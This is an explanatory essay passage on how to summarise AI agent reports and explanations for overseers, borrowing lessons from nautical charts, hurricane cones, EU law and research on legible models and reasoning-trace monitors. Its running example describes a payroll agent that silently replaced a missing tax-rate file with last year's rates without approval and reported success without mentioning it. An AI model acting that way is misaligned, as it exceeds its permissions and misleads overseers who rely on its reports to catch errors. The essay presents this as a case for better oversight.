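The shortest version is for a phone screen:

> **Do not run payroll yet. This year's tax rates were missing, so the agent used last year's.**

The second is for the person deciding what to do next:

> **Payroll should not run yet, because this year's tax rates were missing and the agent used last year's.** It saved them under the missing file's name without asking anyone, and did not mention this when it reported success. Pay could be wrong for any of the 340 employees. All 25 tests pass, but they check only that each employee gets a payslip, not that the amount is right. The program now takes two minutes instead of nine. To finish the job, someone needs to replace the rates file and check a sample of payslips.

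The third is the record, which opens with the same warning:

> **Do not run payroll yet. This year's tax rates were missing, so the agent used last year's.**

| Time | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Read the instructions | They did not mention tax rates |
| 09:14 | Tried to open this year's tax rates | **File not found** |
| 09:15 | Searched the project folder and two backups | Found only last year's rates |
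| 09:17 | **Copied last year's rates under this year's file name** | Copy succeeded, with no request for approval |
| 09:52 | Ran 25 tests | All passed, and none checked an amount |
| 09:55 | Timed the program | Two minutes, down from nine |
| 09:56 | Reported that the program was finished | Did not mention the missing file |

The opening warning must appear at every level of detail, under the rule that protects hazards. Everything else can be added or dropped as the level changes, as features are on a ScaleMaster diagram. The phone version omits the gain in speed, even though that was the point of the job. The test results appear only where there is room to add what the tests didn't check, because "all 25 tests pass" would be misleading by itself. The two shorter versions would also need a notice of what they leave out.

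To check that the levels agree, the company could show each one to a different person and ask whether to run the payroll. All three people should say no, though someone who saw only the agent's original report would probably say yes.

The phone message is enough to find the hazard, the paragraph covers what the manager should check, and the record contains most of what an investigation into responsibility would need. None of the three helps much in predicting what the agent will do next time, because a single task can't show how often it replaces missing files without asking. To predict that, the company would need figures from many tasks, such as "the agent found 14 files missing last month and replaced nine without asking". Those figures require new data, as did the rivers missing from all the students' datasets, and can't be obtained by rewording the report.

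### What law and guidance ask for

The EU's highest court has ruled that a complete technical account can fail as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The agency told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the agency should give her the mathematical formula, among other things. The court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what data protection law required.

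The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the assessment used and how. Neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

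A simple but inaccurate explanation would not be enough either, because it must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied". The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful as well as legible. That requirement is also a reason to be careful with the court's own suggestion, since telling someone what would change a decision can hide the main reason for it.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The customer may then get a short account that she can use to challenge the company's decision.

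According to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be transparent and interpretable. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems, which includes being able to stop them and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". What overseers must be able to do is a sensible starting point for deciding what to show them.

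Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The earlier date, which the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* gives as 2 December, is for stand-alone systems, such as those that score people's credit. The later date is for AI in products, such as lifts, that already have their own EU safety rules.

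The Singapore Consensus is not legally binding, but it had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents includes a legibility principle that an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning should be presented in terms its readers can follow. Those readers include the organisation using the agent, the agent's operators and users, and outsiders affected by its actions. They have different tasks, so one version is unlikely to suit them all.

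Bengio and colleagues distinguish legibility from auditability, which is whether someone can reconstruct what an agent did. The payroll log would have made the agent auditable even if no manager could follow it. They also want organisations to choose which decisions an agent must flag as it makes them, and how important a decision has to be to need flagging. If an agent flags too much, people who constantly receive requests for approval start to approve them without looking. Their report therefore advises matching human involvement to how risky and how reversible an action is.

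### Making the model easier to describe

Developers could instead build models that need less simplification. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, trained small language models whose parts perform operations with a stated meaning. A unit in an ordinary model can have a wide range of values, with no fixed meaning for any of them. Oskin's detectors give a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly something is present, and the model combines them in pairs:

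A and B = A × B

A and not B = A × (1 − B)

If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the first result is 0.72 and the second is 0.18. Oskin restricts only what a unit detects and leaves the model free to learn how to use the result.

A detector is easiest to read if its value is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) added a training penalty of v(1 − v) on each detector's value v. This backfired because the penalty is zero for a detector that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, but also for one that is always 0. In the feed-forward layers, which process information at each position, only 2% of detectors ended up both close to 0 or 1 and responsive to the input.

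Oskin then added a second penalty for detectors that hardly vary, and let each feed-forward unit learn its own blend of logical and ordinary behaviour. In the resulting model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors and 50% of the attention detectors passed the test.

Some predictions in Oskin's model have short explanations. For example, the model predicts "than" after "The cat is much bigger". In an ordinary model of the same size, about 1,200 parts contribute to this prediction. In Oskin's, about 31 do, or 15 if training also discourages detectors from being active together. The main ones among the 15 include a unit that responds to words like "longer" and "more", and an attention component that attends to "bigger". Other predictions, such as "be" after "They will never", still involve hundreds of parts.

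Oskin describes these models as on a par with conventional ones in quality. The table gives results after one and two passes through the training text. In the first test, the model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures how unlikely the right word was according to the model, so lower is better. In the second test, the model identifies which of two sentences is grammatical.

| Model | Last word correct | Perplexity | Grammar correct |
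|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one pass | 25.4% | 109 | 80.7% |
| Legible, one pass | 26.1% | 110 | 79.8% |
| Most legible, one pass | 23.2% | 143 | 80.9% |
| Conventional, two passes | 27.5% | 78 | 82.3% |
| Legible, two passes | 26.2% | 95 | 79.3% |

"On a par" is generous. The most legible model, from the second paper, is behind on two of the three measures, and after two passes the conventional model is ahead on all three. Oskin trained each model only once, so small gaps may be due to chance, but the results also can't rule out a real loss of performance. The models have 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the method would work at a useful size. Training also becomes unstable if much more than half of each feed-forward layer is purely logical.

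Much of even the most legible model is still opaque. Only 18% of the attention detectors in the first six layers pass Oskin's test, compared with 78% in the last six. A detector can also pass without anyone knowing what to call it. Only 39% of the feed-forward detectors lead to output that fits a recognisable category of words. The model also tends to spread abstract ideas over many units.

An overseer could read a fully labelled operation exactly and still not understand it. In one model, a unit that promotes superlatives such as "best" and "worst" computes "A and not B", where A and B both detect determiners, the class of words that includes "the". Oskin doesn't claim to know why that works.

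Labels alone would not make an ordinary model easy to describe. Oskin found that neurons in the conventional model could also be labelled by the words they responded to, and that the difficulty with "than" was how many neurons contributed. An overseer can't read 1,200 labels for every word, so someone has to choose which ones to leave out.

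## Telling the reader what was lost

Whoever leaves something out of a map or an explanation can tell readers about the omission. Mapmakers have long printed notices about what their maps omit, but research shows that many readers ignore or misunderstand them.

### What each notice tells the reader

Readers who see "not to scale" on a map learn not to measure distances on it, but they don't learn what they can still rely on. A better notice for the London Underground diagram would be "Stations are in the right order along each line, but distances and directions are not accurate."

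Many paper nautical charts carry a source diagram, also called a reliability diagram, which is a small map that divides the sea into survey areas. It gives each survey's year, authority and scale, and sometimes the method, according to the International Hydrographic Organization's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012). The diagram doesn't give the accuracy of the depths. Navigators have to work that out from their knowledge of old surveying methods, knowledge that the Australian Hydrographic Service's *Accuracy and Reliability of Charts* calls "something most mariners neither have nor should need".

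The Australian service therefore devised zones of confidence, which other countries adopted. Chartmakers assign each area of a chart to one of six classes. The last column applies the depth limits to a charted depth of 10 metres.

| Class | Position correct to within | Depth correct to within | Search of the seabed | Possible error at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | Complete | 0.6 m |
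| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Complete | 1.2 m |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | Incomplete: uncharted hazards are unlikely but possible | 1.2 m |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | Incomplete: expect some wrong depths | 2.5 m |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Incomplete: expect some very wrong depths | More than 2.5 m |
| U | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Unknown |

Suppose a ship needs 8 metres of water and the chart shows 10. In a class B area, the depth at that point should be at least 8.8 metres, which is enough. In class C it could be as little as 7.5 metres, and the ship could run aground. Class D sets no limit on the error, so the navigator can't calculate a safe margin.

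Classes A2 and B have the same limits for depth error. The main difference is that in class B the surveyors did not search the whole seabed, so they may have missed a rock between two accurate measurements. An error figure for an AI explanation has the same weakness if it covers only what the explanation includes.

A class can also go out of date. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* describes the Goodwin Sands, off the English coast, where a bank moved 1,500 metres between surveys. The chart gave the area class A1 because the latest survey, from 2009, was excellent. That class implies that positions are right to within about 5 metres, but according to the article, the banks were probably several hundred metres from their charted positions. Tests of an AI explanation method can go out of date too if the developer later updates the model.

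Official electronic chart systems also warn crew members who zoom in beyond the scale of the data. Enlarging a 1:50,000 chart to 1:25,000 makes everything on the screen twice as big but adds no detail. A rock that the surveyors misplaced by 50 metres is still 50 metres out, though the larger picture may look more precise.

### Monmonier's alternatives to a single map

Each of these notices qualifies one map. In 1991 Monmonier argued that relying on one map was itself the problem, because readers see only one set of choices about scale, content and classes. Maps had been expensive to make and space for them scarce, but computers were removing that excuse. He proposed six strategies:

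1. Show a sequence of different maps of the same subject, including extreme ones as well as plausible ones.
2. Let readers explore the data for themselves on a computer.
3. Adopt professional standards that call for alternative views and for exploring the effects of design decisions.
4. Disclose the designs the mapmaker tried, including those that fail to support the mapmaker's position.
5. Encourage readers to be sceptical in an informed way.
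6. Create forums, courses and a journal in which critics examine maps as closely as they examine novels.

The six districts with different poverty rates show what alternative views can add. A reader who saw both maps would notice that A and B are in the lowest class each time and F is in the highest, while C, D and E change class. The reader could then be fairly confident about A, B and F, and would know that the classes of the other three depend on where the mapmaker put the breaks.

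Monmonier saw that a sequence could also mislead, since a propagandist could arrange it to be as persuasive as possible. Free exploration is a partial remedy because readers can make the maps the author didn't show. He wanted laws on public access to information to cover this exploration.

For the fourth strategy, he suggested that academic authors deposit notes on their trial designs, or even a transcript of their whole analysis, on a server for anyone who asked. Researchers who publish diagrams of a model's computation could do the same. Suppose they try five cut-offs for an attribution graph and publish the version that best fits their theory. Readers who could see the other four would know whether the main route appears in those too.

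### How mariners use notices

In 2011 the IHO asked mariners how they used these notices and analysed 574 replies, mostly from people with over ten years' experience. Of the 109 who answered about zone diagrams on paper charts, 75% said they used them. Of 193 users of electronic charts, only 23% used the equivalent display. Both use the same classes, so the IHO suspected that mariners disliked the digital version.

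The electronic display is an optional layer that covers the chart with stars. More stars mean better data, so the safest areas attract the most attention. Hydro International's *Improving Uncertainty Visualization in ENCs* reports that another study also found the existing display unintuitive.

People who say they use a diagram may not understand it. In the same survey, 73% said they used the older source diagrams, which require knowledge that most mariners supposedly lack. The most common reason for ignoring the diagrams was having sailed the same route many times. Among the reasons people gave in their own words, the most common was "I trust that the charts are correct". Some people therefore skipped the diagram, which shows how reliable the chart is, because they already trusted the chart.

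The survey also asked whether people understood particular notices, then asked those who said yes to explain them:

| Notice | Said they understood it | Of those, explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Dredged to" a given depth | 98% | 98% |
| "Works in progress" | 93% | 100% |
| "Unsurveyed" | 88% | 94% |
| "Rep'd (1999)", for a danger that someone reported but nobody confirmed | 62% | 36% |
| A depth in upright type, for a less reliable sounding | 44% | 36% |
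| HORACC, an electronic chart's code for horizontal accuracy | 24% | 57% |

Readers did best with plain words printed on the chart. Many people thought that upright type meant a change of units. Grading was strict for "Rep'd (1999)", because an answer counted as wrong if it didn't say that the danger was unconfirmed. Even so, asking readers whether they understand a notice is clearly a poor way to find out if they do.

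After the survey, the IHO's working group decided to drop the zone classes from its next standard for electronic charts. The UNH Center for Coastal and Ocean Mapping's *Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display* (2022) compared five possible replacements for the stars. Two used countable textures. The best data had single lines or dots, the next class had pairs, and so on up to five, so the worst data stood out most. The other three relied on colour.

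Among 94 survey responses, nearly all from mariners, the two countable textures together received 71% of first-place rankings for the daytime display and 61% for the dusk display. In a separate experiment, 26 students had to identify the class at a marked point. They were fastest and made the fewest errors with the dots, and were fastest with them even without a key. They were slowest with transparent colours, which had very high error rates. These results show that people can read the new symbols, but not that a navigator would choose a safer course because of them.

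### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center introduced its forecast cone in 2002 to show how uncertain a storm's path is. Forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre and join the circles into a cone. Each circle is large enough to contain about two thirds of their forecast errors from the previous five years, so the cone widens as forecasts become less certain further ahead. The cone's width doesn't show the size of the storm, and by design the storm's centre moves outside the cone about one time in three.

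Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, studied how people in Florida understand the cone. According to WUSF (2022), a public radio station, their survey of more than 2,800 people found that 44% thought the cone showed the size of the storm and 40% thought it showed where damage would occur. Only 18% answered all five questions about the cone correctly. PreventionWeb reports that better-educated people were more likely to misread some parts of it.

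Researchers have tried replacing the cone with a sample of possible storm tracks. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed 179 students either the cone or the tracks. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said it showed the storm getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks.

The tracks caused a different mistake, because people treated a few examples as if they were the only possible paths. In a second experiment, 43 students had to choose which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. When one of the sample tracks crossed the farther rig, people chose that rig 44% of the time, compared with under 2% when the track crossed the closer one.

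Moving dots may work better than the cone. Medical Xpress (2021) describes experiments in which students decided whether to evacuate a town. With the cone, most chose to evacuate when the town was inside the cone, but few did when the town was just outside. With moving dots, the share who chose to evacuate fell gradually as the town got further from the centre. The gradual response is more sensible because the risk doesn't stop at the cone's edge.

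Adding an explanation to the cone has had mixed results. Millet, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation*, tested the original cone and two redesigns on 43 university students. Participants divided 100 points among eight directions to show where they thought the storm's centre would go. The score was the total difference from estimates by three meteorologists, so lower was better:

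| Design | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|
| Original cone | 41.4 |
| Blurred edge, with text on "How to Read the Cone" | 45.7 |
| Graded shading, separate maps for warnings and a longer explanation | 43.2 |

The first redesign was significantly worse than the original, and the second was no better. Eye tracking showed that people spent a larger share of their time on the first redesign's instructions than on the original's, so they had not overlooked them. However, some found the blurred cone too faint to see properly, so the text may not have been the problem. In two earlier experiments, a written explanation of the cone reduced the misconceptions people stated, though it lowered their estimates of damage in only one.

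Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* describes a test of a newer version of the cone graphic, which colours the inland areas covered by storm watches and warnings. The new version helped people identify areas under a watch but not areas under a warning, and it did not change their plans to protect themselves. Both maps had a banner explaining that conditions can be hazardous outside the cone, so the study didn't measure the banner's effect. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season* that the National Hurricane Center changed the cone again in 2026 and is testing an expanded version.

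### Equivalents for AI explanations

These studies tested charts and weather maps, so they can only suggest what would work for AI explanations. But each of the main devices has a counterpart:

| Device on maps | Counterpart for an AI explanation | Example | What the overseer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone of confidence | A stated error figure | "This rule matched the model's decision in 940 of 1,000 test cases, all of them loans under £20,000" | Whether this case is one of the errors |
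| Source diagram | The kind of material shown | "A second model's summary of the reasoning trace" | Whether the trace reflects the computation |
| Area marked "unsurveyed" | A list of what was dropped | "Leaves out two approaches that the model abandoned" | What the author didn't know was missing |
| Free exploration | A link to the raw trace or log | "Abandoned approaches: lines 210 to 340" | Whether there is a hazard elsewhere in the record |
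| Alternative views | A second explanation made differently | "Deleting each word in turn gives a different ranking" | Any error that both explanations share |

An error figure should come with the cases it covers and, where possible, the size of the worst error, which an average can hide. Error nodes in an attribution graph are a better disclosure than a single score for the whole graph, because they show where the explanation stops.

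A link should go to the relevant lines and describe what they contain, unlike the outline on Vestas Wind's chart, which showed only that more detail existed. Linking to the raw trace is possible only if the company releases the trace.

A second explanation is most useful if it could contradict the first. Two summaries by the same model may both leave out its uncertainty. An overseer would learn more from seeing both explanations of the review "superb, not bad", each with a few words on what it tests, than from seeing either alone.

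### The licensing statement

In November 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a more formal notice, called a licensing statement, for claims about reasoning traces. "Licensing" here refers to what the evidence entitles someone to conclude, not to legal permission. The statement gives the property that someone is claiming, such as faithfulness, and the kind of material they examined. It then lists each link between the model and the conclusion, and marks it in one of three ways:

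- Supported: researchers tested the link and found evidence for it.
- Unsupported: researchers tested the link and did not find enough evidence. The link may still exist.
- Assumed: nobody has tested the link. The statement must explain how someone could.

A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported. A single unsupported link means that it is not licensed. If no link is unsupported but at least one is assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed. The statement for the university's tutoring assistant, which may defer to a supposed expert, includes these links:

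| Link | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to trace | Unsupported | Most traces mention the expert, but tests inside the model did not show that they reflect how it reached its answers |
| Trace to answer | Assumed | Researchers could test this by editing steps in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes |
| Trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Supported | The monitor, a second model, sorted all 22 test cases correctly |

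The third link allows the university to flag swayed answers, and the first rules out showing students the trace as the assistant's actual reasoning. The university may treat an answer as based on the written reasoning only if someone tests the second link.

A licensing statement can itself lose information when shortened. Li and colleagues print a short version of this one in their main text and a full version in an appendix. The full version discloses that the monitor had the answer key, that a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, and that 22 correct verdicts out of 22 are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 84.6%. The short version omits all of this and licenses the monitor for "cases like these", while the full version limits it to the cases in the test. A university that read only the short version might use the monitor on questions without an answer key, where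 nobody has tested it.

The method could also cover AI companies' summaries of traces by adding a link from the trace to the summary. Outsiders can't compare the two, so they would have to mark that link as assumed. An overseer then couldn't conclude that a model had no doubts just because the summary mentioned none.

Li and colleagues wrote the statement as a standard for reporting research and did not test how readers understand it. Mariners had trouble with codes, so a plain sentence such as "nobody has tested whether the answer depends on this reasoning" would probably work better for most overseers than "conditionally licensed".

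### A notice for the missing tax file

In the payroll example, the one-paragraph report to the manager could end with this notice:

> This report comes from the agent's log, which shows what the agent did but not why. Nobody has checked any pay amounts. The report leaves out where the agent searched for the missing file, which is recorded in log entries 09:14 to 09:17.

The notice is short because it covers only what might affect the manager's next step. It identifies the source, what remains unchecked and what the report omits. Its last sentence directs the manager to the entries about the missing file rather than to the top of the log. It doesn't give an error figure because no one has measured one.

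The report still needs the warning at the top, because a manager who skips the notice of what was left out would otherwise run the payroll. The phone version has less room, so after the warning it could end with just "Log: 09:14 to 09:17".

### General disclaimers and specific notices

A company could instead put the same sentence under every report: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." This is true, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which report to check. Suppose an agent writes 100 reports, each on a different job, and in five of those jobs it replaced a missing file. If all 100 reports carry the disclaimer, a report that carries it still has a 5% chance of being one of the five.

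Now suppose a program reads the logs and adds a notice to each report where it detects a replaced file. It marks four of the five reports that involve a replaced file and wrongly marks two of the other 95. Four of the six marked reports (67%) then involve a replaced file, compared with one of the 94 unmarked reports (about 1%). The overseer can start with the six marked reports instead of all 100.

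The overseer may treat the other 94 as safe, as people did with towns just outside the hurricane cone, even though one of the 94 still contains a replaced file. The company should therefore also explain what the program can't detect, for example "This check finds replaced files but not wrong figures in the original files." This kind of limitation applies to every report and has no particular place in any of them, so a general notice is useful for it.

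When the author knows where something was left out, a notice at that point should work better than a general disclaimer. Readers often fail to notice a missing step, and a general disclaimer doesn't show them where to look. The payroll report puts its notice right after "All 25 tests pass", where it explains what the tests check. The mariners' survey is consistent with this, since people understood "Unsurveyed" on the chart far better than a code they had to look up. But those notices differed in wording as well as position, so the survey doesn't prove that position made the difference.

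### Whether notices shift the blame

Some people may object that a notice protects its author more than its reader, because the author can blame the reader for ignoring it if something goes wrong. The licence warning for Vestas Wind's chart could be used this way. The Australian Hydrographic Office's *Accuracy and Reliability of Paper Nautical Charts* (2026) still tells mariners that safe navigation requires "a comprehensive understanding" of charts' limitations. In Hydro International's *The Use and Misuse of Nautical Charts*, a hydrographer complains that hydrographers often wrongly assume mariners know as much as they do.

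The objection is right when an author's notice passes on a problem that the reader can't solve. An applicant who learns that an explanation is "approximate" can't test the bank's model, and a busy overseer can't read the log behind every report.

A notice also doesn't excuse an omission the author could easily have avoided. A report with room for a general warning like "AI can make mistakes" also has room for a specific one like "tax rates missing".

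Specific notices, however, can make an author easier to hold responsible, because other people can check them. An investigator can find out whether a rule matched 940 of 1,000 decisions, or whether a summary left out only two abandoned approaches, while nobody can show that "AI can make mistakes" was false. Anyone with a better survey could likewise check the sentence that US mapmakers printed in the legend under the 1947 standards.

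Authors can also test a notice by showing the explanation to some readers with it and to others without it. If both groups make the same mistaken decision, the notice isn't helping readers, and the author should change the explanation itself. Similarly, when the IHO's working group learned how few mariners used the stars, it asked for more training but also set out to replace the display.
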